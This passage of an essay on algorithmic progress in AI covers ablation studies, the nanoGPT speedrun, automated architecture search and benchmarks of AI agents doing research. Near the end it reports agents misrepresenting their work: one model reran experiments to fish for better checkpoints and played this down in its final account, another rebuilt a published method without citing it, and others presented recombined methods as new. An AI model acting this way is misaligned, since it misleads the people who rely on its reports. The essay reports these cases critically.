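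Hinton and his colleagues may well have been right that convolutional networks handle new viewpoints badly. But several remedies could address this, including simply training on more images and distorting them in different ways. They knew from their diagnosis what to improve, but it did not guarantee that gradient descent would produce the hierarchy they wanted.

### Useful mistakes and unwritten judgement

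Someone who believes in insight can reply that a false explanation can still be useful. Ioffe and Szegedy controlled the size of the numbers inside the network because they thought unstable distributions were the problem. The smoother-loss explanation supports doing much the same thing. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) rejects the original explanation but says it deserves no more criticism than thousands of equally vague claims. It also suggests that the broader principles behind batch normalization, such as rescaling and adding noise, may lead to further inventions.

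However, a wrong explanation can discourage useful experiments. A researcher who accepted the internal covariate shift explanation would have had no reason to try the other forms of rescaling that Santurkar and colleagues tested, since some of them made the shift worse.

Checking every explanation before publication would also take time. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that AlexNet introduced several techniques at once without ablations, and that some later proved unnecessary. They suggest that waiting might not have been worthwhile, because the results were so important and the experiments required so much computation. But they also say that careful experiments on nonlinear functions and other details of training had helped make deep learning successful.

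A better reply is that skilled researchers can know what to try without being able to write down why. Lipton and Steinhardt say that insight "does not necessarily mean theory" and can also come from studying a system's errors. Unwritten judgement is valuable, but it isn't insight as defined here, because nobody can check an unstated diagnosis.

Shazeer helped invent several of the changes that passed the 2021 retest, including the gated layers and two designs that send each word to a different specialized part of the network. That is more than we would expect from someone choosing designs at random. But he also helped run the retest, which used software he had helped write. His ideas may have done well partly because he had developed them in that software.

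## Whether progress comes from a few large advances or many small ones

Most of the changes that still helped in the retests, including Shazeer's gated layers, improved the transformer only slightly. That fits Robin Hanson's claim that most of the value in innovation comes from many small steps. The move from the LSTM to the transformer looks much larger, but comparing it with the small steps requires a common unit.

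An advance is better measured by the computation it saves than by the drop in loss, because a drop of 0.05 is easy for a bad model and very hard for a good one. Suppose the word predictor takes 100 hours to reach a loss of 3.20, and 80 hours once it has a gate. The gate's compute-equivalent gain is 100/80, or 1.25. If normalization then cuts the 80 hours to 40, its gain is 2, and the two changes together have a gain of 2.5.

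The gain can also vary with the amount of computation, C. Take two invented designs:

- old: loss = 2 + 1.5 × C^(−0.10)
- new: loss = 2 + 1.5 × C^(−0.12)

| Computation used by the old design | Computation the new design needs for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion | 100 |

The new design is a scale-dependent improvement. A change that halved the computation at every size would be scale-invariant.

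### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for that figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one, and measured how much more computation the network needed after each change.

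| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a variant of gradient descent, instead of the ordinary kind | 1.67 |
| Newer "rotary" position markers instead of sine waves | 1.44 |
| A SwiGLU gate instead of an ungated layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalization | 1.09 |
| A different schedule for the size of the training steps | Under 1.05 |

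These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate effects, including the switch from the LSTM, suggests that the complete modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than an original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the experiment would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

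Part of the shortfall may come from how they measured the combined gain. Based on their separate effects, four changes made since 2017 should together give a gain of 3.55. The measured gain is only 1.33 using curves fitted to many models, but 2.7 using single training runs, which is how they had measured the separate effects. The gains overlap by either method, but much less when measured with single training runs.

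Some improvements were too hard to test at this size. Published estimates suggest gains of about 2x for mixture of experts (a design that sends each token through only a few of many specialized parts), 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of dividing text into tokens. These raise the total to about 76x, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Two changes that matter more at larger scale

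Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. They estimate that no model can get below a loss of about 1.9 on this text. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the part of the loss above 1.9 by about 14 per cent for the LSTM and 19 per cent for the transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows as computation increases. Restoring the older versions of four components hardly changed the transformer's rate of improvement.

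The other scale-dependent change, which was not architectural, was in how to divide extra computation between training a bigger model and using more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of it on size. With 100 times the computation, their rule makes the model about 29 times larger and uses 3.5 times as much text. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow equally, by 10 times each. By Gundlach's formula, the newer rule saves almost nothing on a training run of 10¹⁹ operations but is 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²², a typical amount for a notable model in 2023.

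Extending the curves to that budget gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Later components and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. If two tenfold gains combine into a hundredfold gain, each counts for half of the total. On this measure, two changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain, which is good evidence against a steady accumulation of equal small steps.

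The exact numbers are much less certain, because the largest model had 29 million weights and the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than that of any of the training runs. If the difference between the two rates of improvement is a quarter smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes account for most of the total across that range. A total of 3,360 still differs from Anson Ho's estimate by a factor of 6.5, though that estimate may be about ten times too high, according to a later criticism of how such estimates select their models.

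The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because its training cut off the error signal after 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens in a passage. This setup follows a strong recipe from before the transformer, but researchers have spent far less time learning how to train large LSTMs than large transformers. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap.

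If the result holds, it supports the third camp as well as people who believe in a few great ideas. The transformer gave an estimated 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets and a much larger one at 2023 budgets, although the basic design was the same. Much of what looks like a stream of new ideas may therefore be the growing benefit of an old one as budgets rise. The apparent speed of progress also depends on the comparison. The efficiency of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but remains twice that of ordinary transformers of the same size.

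### What small trials can miss

Testing ideas on small models takes little compute, but it can lead a lab to reject the most valuable ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts brings a gain of 1.1 times at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. A lab that tested it only at the smaller size might decide it wasn't worth pursuing. An improvement could even be harmful at small scale, as the Vision Transformer was when trained on only 9 million images.

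The 2020 rule for model size is an example of small experiments misleading careful researchers. Later studies traced the mistake to the small size of the models tested, an incomplete count of their weights, and a warm-up period that was the same length for every model size. Within the range Kaplan and colleagues tested, their rule and the better one gave similar results.

This weakens the combination claim, because someone who keeps whatever scores better on a small model has no reason to keep a change that shows little benefit there. A researcher who has diagnosed the obstacle might know that it gets worse as models grow. But a lab with enough resources can also identify useful changes without a diagnosis by testing each one at several model sizes and extrapolating to larger ones.

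Davidson, who asks whether AI could rapidly improve AI without more hardware, thinks scale dependence inflates estimates of recent progress only a little. He guesses that companies compare each new model with the previous year's methods. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The new methods are then 3.3 times as efficient. Tested at last year's budget of 10²⁵ operations, they might be 2.5 times as efficient. The difference is modest because the budget has only tripled, whereas budgets grew far more between 2012 and 2023.

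### The nanoGPT speedrun

Small steps are easier to count in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Under the project's rules, as copied on ecosyste.ms, contestants must train a model with 124 million active weights to a validation loss of 3.28 on one machine with eight H100 graphics processors. Because the hardware and the target are fixed, contestants can win only by improving the method or the code.

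Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.4 minutes by spring 2026, through a series of 77 records. In June a group called Recursive, which uses AI to do AI research, lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Backlist's *@ypwang61*. The new record is 35 times as fast as the starting time.

If the 77 records had all cut the time by the same proportion, each would have cut it by 4.4 per cent. The actual cuts varied a lot. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates for 16 of the smaller ones, and the table below lists some of these alongside two of the best-known advances.

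| Improvement | Time saved | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, a new optimizer | 21% (from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes) | Original research for the speedrun |
| Skip connections between distant layers | 8% (from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes) | Image networks of 2015 |
| A changing limit on how far attention reaches | 4 seconds | Adjustment of an existing component |
| Faster software for attention | 3 seconds | Engineering |
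| No feed-forward step in the first layer | 1.5 seconds | Removal of an existing component |
| A gate on attention | 0.5 seconds | Old component in a new place |

An optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The gradient for a table of weights is a mixture of many independent directions, and a few strong ones usually dominate. Muon makes their strengths nearly equal, so the network also learns from the weak ones. It does this with an old numerical method that needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do fast. In its simplest form, each round replaces a strength s with

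1.5s − 0.5s³

A strength of 0.9 rises to 0.99 in one round, while a strength of 0.1 reaches only 0.66 after five rounds and passes 0.99 after eight. Muon uses a faster formula of the same kind.

Muon is the best candidate for insight in the table, because it changes a specific feature of ordinary training steps. It is harder to establish whether its inventors had correctly identified how that feature does harm before they tested the fix. The skip connections were borrowed by analogy from a network called U-Net, which passes information from its early layers directly to the matching late ones. A later record, from January 2026, used a new kind of attention that combines pairs of heads, so contestants were still inventing components after dozens of rounds of tuning.

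Muon accounts for about 7 per cent of the total logarithmic improvement up to spring 2026, and the skip connections for about 2 per cent. No advance in the speedrun came close to the transformer's 72 per cent share in Gundlach's reconstruction. None of the 16 smaller improvements in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* saved more than 4 seconds. The ten changes to the model or its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and the six engineering changes saved about 9.

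Over the whole contest, engineering seems to matter less. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* compares the computation and time used by successive record holders and finds that the two fell together, and that other savings were relatively minor. AI models estimated the computation by reading the code, but if their estimates are roughly right, most of the 32-fold speedup by spring 2026 was a compute-equivalent gain.

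On a logarithmic scale, the speedrun's gain is more than half as large as the 352-fold gain from the transformer. A gain that large from small steps is surprising, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the newer components they tested add very little at small scale. But they tested only a handful of well-known components, so their ablations could not detect any gains from the many less famous ones. The speedrun also began from a plain baseline and has a single narrow target, so some of its records probably wouldn't help any other model.

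Muon was also adopted for several large models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. Small trials can therefore find improvements that still work at a much larger scale, even if they miss others.

The speedrun is still a biased sample of how progress happens. Contestants start from the previous record, which encourages them to modify it rather than replace it, and a promising design that begins 10 per cent slower cannot win. The list of records also leaves out failed attempts. AI agents now compete too, but Prime Intellect, a company that ran such agents, found that they relied on human records for new ideas.

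### Data, reinforcement learning and Kaplan's assessment

The speedrun tests better methods on much the same training text, but AI companies also improve the text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, because losses measured on different text are not comparable. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain.

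"Better models" here includes changes to the optimizer and other settings, so architecture alone probably contributed even less. The period also begins two years after the transformer appeared, so the results don't include a change that large. In addition, 10¹⁹ operations is a small amount of compute, so changes that help more at larger scales may look weak. The result is best read as evidence about the years between large architectural changes, when data seems to have contributed more than new components.

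Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 rule favoured larger models, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) publishes the company's record of pretraining loss, which is a model's loss after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

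This counts against the simplest version of the third camp's view, that models improve mainly because companies spend more on each training run. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If better methods come from running more experiments on more chips, computing power is still a cause of algorithmic progress. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) also pointed out that Kaplan's figure allows for exceptions, since "most" is consistent with the largest models having used more.

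The loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.250 for one in April 2026, 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. The drops in 2026 were small, but each model may contain dozens of changes, and a company could also introduce one large advance gradually. The curve therefore shows that methods as a whole improved, but not how many improvements there were, and it combines the effects of data, architecture and training.

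Some large gains don't appear in pretraining loss. Three Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025 had the same pretraining loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149, against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the lower pretraining loss. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan attributes such differences to large-scale reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an outside estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though these models also use more computation for each answer. So at least one recent advance was large and did not depend on a new architecture.

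### Major architectures and new kinds of complexity

Large architectural advances might have something in common. Cooper, Meyer and colleagues looked for a pattern in *On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks* (2026). They described each architecture's main building block as a set of operations on tables of numbers, then counted the block's parts in five ways. The table shows four of these counts for the designs they consider fundamental.

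| | Fully connected (1986) | Convolutional (1998) | Residual (2016) | Transformer (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tables of numbers | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Most tables that one operation combines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Most separate indices in one operation | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

An ordinary layer multiplies one table by another. Attention, without its exponential formula, multiplies three at once:

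yᵢₑ = Σⱼ Σ_d qᵢ_d × kⱼ_d × vⱼₑ

Here q and k are the lists that attention compares, v holds the information it averages, and the four indices are i, j, d and e. Each later design in the table was the first of the group to increase some count. Cooper and colleagues suggest that researchers could use untried kinds of complexity as a guide to the next major architecture.

The pattern depends heavily on the choice of designs, which leaves out the LSTM. The LSTM's several gates need many more operations than a convolution, so including it would put the first rise in the number of operations in 1997, well before residual networks. Greater complexity is also not enough for a design to succeed. A vision design from 2024 has 27 operations and 45 tables in its main block, but it did not replace the transformer.

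The study is more useful as evidence about insight. Cooper and colleagues say that researchers found every known operation on three or more tables "accidentally". The inventors described these operations as sequences of ordinary ones and weren't trying to combine three tables. The transformer's team, for example, wanted short paths and parallel computation, and the new complexity was a side effect.

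Deliberately searching for complex operations gave mixed results. Cooper and colleagues generated 3,028 random architectures of widely varying accuracy. One with fewer than 200,000 weights reached 65.5 per cent accuracy on a collection of small images, while MobileNetV2, a well-known efficient network with 2.5 million weights, reached 64.3 per cent. But about three-quarters of the smaller network's weights were in its first stage, which came from an existing residual network, and the best result from so many candidates is likely to be partly luck. The experiment shows that random combination can produce something good at small scale, but not how often such a design would become a major advance.

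### Why a large gain need not mean a large insight

In Gundlach's reconstruction, the 72 per cent attributed to the transformer covers a whole package of changes. The experiment compares a single-layer LSTM with a network that has attention, residual connections, normalization and many layers. Researchers had published each of those components before the transformer, some of them to solve quite different problems. The switch to the transformer can be counted as one huge advance or as several earlier advances that worked much better together, and the experiment doesn't measure how much each component contributed.

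The transformer's team could not have measured the later gain either. In 2017 they expected faster training because they had correctly identified a specific problem with recurrence. That diagnosis didn't show that the advantage over LSTMs would grow to several hundredfold as training compute increased. Much of the 352-fold figure comes from that growth, so the eventual value of the diagnosis depended on other people building much larger computers.

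A better balance between model size and the amount of training text saved more computation than any single component in Gundlach's ablations, and it came from repeating an earlier measurement more carefully on larger models. Dividing attention scores by 8 changed only one number in the design, though it rested on an unusually clear calculation of why large scores make the gradient disappear.

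## What AI systems find when they search for designs themselves

People made almost all the improvements measured so far, and they left few records of the designs they tried and abandoned. A program that proposes designs, trains each one and builds on the best can keep a complete record. It also comes closest to pure trial combination, so its results are a good test of how much proposing and scoring designs can achieve.

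### Architecture search before language models

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one neural network to design others. Their controller, a recurrent network, chose the features of an image-recognition network one at a time, such as the size of a filter or whether to connect two distant layers. They trained each network and rewarded the controller according to that network's accuracy on held-out images, which made successful choices more likely in later rounds. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 designs on 800 graphics processors, and the best one was nearly as accurate as the leading human designs on CIFAR-10.

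The controller may have contributed little to the search's success. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search, which ignores earlier results, did about as well as several leading search methods. A likely reason is that people had chosen the options so well that good designs were common. A hundred random picks have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one good design if one in twenty is good, but only a 0.01 per cent chance if one in a million is. Much of the knowledge was therefore already in the list of options, which included components people had invented, such as convolution.

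The same year, the computer scientist Jeff Clune predicted that search would eventually replace hand design. Like Sutton, he argued from history. In vision, for example, learned features had replaced handmade ones once researchers had enough data and computing power. Clune expected the same to happen to architectures, learning algorithms and the tasks AI systems train on.

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that early search programs could only select from a space that humans had defined. The researchers tried to remove this limit by having language models write the code for new architectures.

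### How ASI-ARCH works

Their system, ASI-ARCH, worked on linear attention, a family of designs that avoids comparing every word with every other. A model of this kind keeps what it has read in a table S of fixed size. In DeltaNet, the design from which the search started, each new word changes the table as follows:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀ

Here k is a list of numbers that works as a label, v is the content to store under that label, and β sets the size of the change. Multiplying S by k gives what the table currently holds under the label. The difference in brackets is therefore the table's error, and the model corrects only that. Multiplying by kᵀ, which is k written as a row, turns the correction into a table.

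ASI-ARCH repeats six steps:

1. It picks one of the ten best designs so far as a parent, and four of the next forty as further examples. It adds three notes from a collection of about 150, which summarize roughly 100 papers on linear attention. The system chooses the notes by comparing the weaknesses it found in an earlier experiment with the situations each note covers.
2. A language model writes a reason for a new design, together with the code.
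3. Another model compares the reason with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects superficial variants. Further checks look for faults in the code, such as letting the network see the word it has to predict.
4. The system trains the design as a network of 20 million weights on a billion tokens. If the code crashes, a debugging model repairs it. A monitor stops any run that is more than twice as slow as DeltaNet or has a suspiciously low loss.
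5. The design receives a score.
6. A language model compares the result with those of the parent and other close relatives, writes an explanation of the difference and stores it for later rounds.

The score is

⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on tests) + judge]

where σ is the sigmoid, which stops one very large improvement from dominating. The judge is a language model that gives a mark between 0 and 1 for qualities such as simplicity, efficiency and novelty. A design can therefore rise in the ranking partly because its code looks elegant. The judge's influence grew after about 900 experiments, when most of the leading designs had reached the flat part of the sigmoid.

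### What ASI-ARCH found

The system ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet at the small size. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these with 340 million weights and selected 105 that they consider state of the art. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU hours.

The table gives average accuracy at the largest size. Mamba2, a state-space model, was the strongest human design in the comparison.

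| | 8 tests used during the search | 6 new tests | All 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Average of the five ASI-ARCH designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |
| Best ASI-ARCH design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

The best design scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, while Mamba2 scored 0.34 points higher. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the best design's gain, because in the retest of transformer changes by Zhao and colleagues, repeated runs of a model of about this size had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, although on different tests. But the best design gained 1.52 points on the tests that had guided the search and only 0.25 on the new ones, which suggests that the search partly overfitted to the tests that guided it. One of the five designs did worse overall than Mamba2.

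The new designs also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 per cent more memory, while Mamba2 was 12 per cent slower and used no extra memory. A comparison at equal training time would therefore be less favourable to ASI-ARCH.

More than three-quarters of the small designs beat DeltaNet, so good designs were common in this search, as in the handmade lists of the earlier programs. Here the language models narrowed the options, using what they had learned from human work. The number of selected designs grew steadily with the number of experiments, and Xu and colleagues conclude that more computation reliably brings more discoveries. But the count includes every design that passes a fixed standard, even if it closely resembles others. About 78 per cent of the selected designs found after the first 900 experiments had parents from those first 900.

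The best designs mostly send information along several parallel paths, with gates that control how much each path contributes. They use gating and convolution more consistently than the rejected designs, and rarely use exotic ideas such as mechanisms borrowed from physics. This fits Hanson's claim that new architectures mostly rearrange old parts. Xu and colleagues asked a language model to classify the origin of each design's components.

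| Source of the idea | 105 selected designs | All other designs |
|---|---|---|
| Notes on the literature | 48.6% | 51.9% |
| The system's own experiments | 44.8% | 37.7% |
| Original | 6.6% | 10.4% |

These percentages depend on a language model's guesses about where each idea came from. The models that proposed the designs were also trained on a great deal of text before the search began, so an idea that seems original may come from a paper that isn't in the notes. And since the system supplied three notes from the literature in every round, a large share of ideas was almost certain to be attributed to the literature. The comparison between columns is more informative, because the same classifier labelled both. It suggests that learning from earlier experiments helped, and that original ideas succeeded less often than borrowed ones.

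Some of what the system learned also improved other architectures. It summarized the successful designs as general rules and applied them to three more architectures, each with 340 million weights. The average score rose by 2.05 points for GLA, which is closely related to DeltaNet, but by only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for the third. These gains are again for selected variants.

### Agents on the speedrun

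Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, lacks most of ASI-ARCH's components. An AI agent edits the training code of a small transformer, runs a short training session and keeps the change if the loss falls. In one long run it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by 11 per cent, an average of about 0.6 per cent each. The agent found these small gains by trial and error, but it didn't choose changes at random, because it could draw on the research literature.

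Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes a larger test on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun, where human record-holders had already found many of the improvements. This version counts training steps instead of seconds, so most of the gains come from the optimizer rather than the architecture. The company made 153 runs with 18 models, giving each run eight graphics processors and up to about eight days. The agents had no internet access. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps and knew that a better one existed. The human record was 2,600 steps.

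| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

The exact ranking is uncertain because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect usually started several runs and continued only the best. But the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

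None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques that worked all resembled published ones, and nearly all the models found the same ideas. The models differed much more in how they tested those ideas. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single run, or when their own programming errors had made it fail. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful form of normalization this way. Stronger models repeated experiments with unclear results, removed earlier changes that no longer helped, and retried rejected ideas whenever the rest of the recipe had changed.

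When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Automated trial and error can therefore find some interactions that testing one change at a time would miss, at least when the agent looks for them.

Agents have also improved the software that runs an architecture. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* describes how an AI system called TTT-Discover rewrote the code for AlphaFold's triangle updates and beat the best human versions by over 15 per cent. The engineers who set the task said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Another contest is to train a network to 94 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on a single graphics processor. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 got further in this contest than Claude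 Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, whose changes were mostly shallow.

### Asking agents for a new method

A speedrun rewards any change that lowers the number, including careful tuning. Other tests in 2026 measured invention more directly. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tasks that each require a better version of one component. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and had each paper's authors grade the answers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents must invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they have never seen.

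| Test | Number of tasks | Resources for each attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLS-Bench | 140 | 20 actions, including at most 3 test runs | Best agent scored 36.0; best human methods scored 42.6 |
| Unpublished papers | 2 | Six days, $3,000 for the language model, and graphics processors | The original authors rejected both papers |
| InnovationEval | 1 | 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time | Two models achieved 15 and 2 per cent of the human method's gain |

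MLS-Bench is designed to separate invention from tuning. An agent can edit only the component being tested, cannot enlarge the network beyond a limit, and has to do well in at least three settings. For each measurement, the worst of several published methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. The human average is below 50 because different methods are best in different settings.

The best agent overall, Claude Opus 4.6, improved from 28.1 on its first attempt to 36.0 on its last. It beat the human score on optimization tasks by 50.1 to 41.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the human score on deep-learning tasks, which include architecture, by 44.8 to 41.3. So agents can sometimes improve on published methods. But experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. The agents usually gave no reason why the few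 truly new components should help. Weak results from such components would fit the insight claim, but they would also fit the view that most new ideas fail.

The agents in the unpublished-paper test, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken software and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses were similar to those of the human researchers, but they soon rejected the most ambitious ones because of results on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments, and many of the criticisms matched those that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their conclusions instead of changing their approach. One human grader called a conclusion drawn from a few failed attempts "a huge leap".

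One paper was about how to describe and control the personalities a language model can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. Neither was about architecture. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, nearly all the same weaknesses appeared.

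InnovationEval used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements due to luck, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent, and they say even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. In a longer report with the same title, Owen (2026) gives a figure of 2 per cent for Claude Fable 5, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement in their shorter account.

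Both models also reran almost identical experiments, which lets a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final account mentioned them only in passing. Kirgis and colleagues found no such behavior in their own experiments, where agents gave up attractive claims too easily. Automated research therefore does not always lead to dishonest selection, but an automated search that reports its own scores needs independent checks. Prime Intellect had learned this from earlier runs and required each speedrun record to pass a fixed test over eight training runs.

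Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully matched the original, and Fable 5 failed to match it even when the researchers gave it the paper.

A more recent test had a similar outcome. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported in November that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges. Each agent had 12 hours and had to devise its own experiments and measures of success.

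### Why agents invent so little

An agent can try known components in many combinations, but this may eventually stop producing improvements. The next improvement would then need a component nobody has made, and someone would have to understand the problem well enough to imagine it. Prime Intellect's results fit this explanation, since even the strongest models found no fundamentally new method in 153 runs. This surprised the company, because the agents seemed to understand optimizers deeply.

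More computation did not solve the problem in MLS-Bench either. Sampling many first proposals or allowing more rounds of experiments helped with simpler tasks, but the gains soon stopped. On a harder deep-learning task, the best result stayed below the best human method. An evolutionary search, somewhat like ASI-ARCH's, maintained or raised scores in the settings the agent could see but lowered them in a hidden one. Extra reading brought only modest gains. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested agents on whole research projects, also concludes that computation is not the bottleneck. Both agents in the main unpublished-paper experiments used less than half of their language-model budget.

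The alternative is that these systems had too little time or skill. Fable 5 had closed 41 per cent of the gap in the speedrun after one day and 82 per cent after almost nine days. Newer models also did much better than older ones. GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent of the gap and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 per cent. The MLS-Bench results come from models older than either. If the systems were held back by a limit on what recombination can achieve, results should not improve so quickly from one model to the next, unless newer models are combining parts more skilfully and have not yet reached that limit.

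InnovationEval also supports the second explanation. An agent that fails when given the SDPO paper doesn't lack the idea, so it must have implemented or tested the idea badly. Agents that hadn't seen the paper may have failed for the same reason. SDPO is also a demanding standard, since Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded. Most human researchers with 3,000 hours of computing time and no knowledge of SDPO would probably not invent anything as good. The human methods in MLS-Bench are likewise the best that whole fields have produced over years.

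The agents began with much the same ideas as the experts, so a shortage of ideas is a poor explanation for the rejected papers. The agents lacked the judgement to recognize when a negative result was too weak to count. Sutskever described the same problem of deciding whether a failed experiment means that the idea is wrong or only that the test was bad. In MLS-Bench, agents that could divide their computation freely between trials with small and large models usually did worse than agents with a fixed plan, and only one of the five improved. Choosing experiments well also takes understanding, even if not the kind that produces a new component.

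Kirgis's collaborators disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they settled on an early conclusion and could not use criticism to move past it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, mention this disagreement and acknowledge that they are known for their position on whether AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They expect rapid gains where a program can check success, such as making existing systems more efficient, but doubt that these gains will spread to all of AI research.

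Lack of time and skill explains most of the failures so far, but it explains the lack of novelty less well. The strongest agents in the speedrun had days of computing time and tested ideas carefully, yet they still succeeded with known methods. They may have had little reason to try unknown ones, since combining known methods reduced the number of steps enough to close most of the gap. The same is true of people who enter speedruns.

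### Agents that diagnose

If agents began to invent major architectures, that alone would not show that blind trial works. ASI-ARCH identifies weaknesses in a design, looks for a matching remedy in the literature and writes down a reason for the change before testing it. Such a reason counts as insight if it is correct and specific enough to single out that change. But a language model can produce a convincing reason for almost any change, so someone would have to test the reason with further experiments, as Santurkar and colleagues did for batch normalization.

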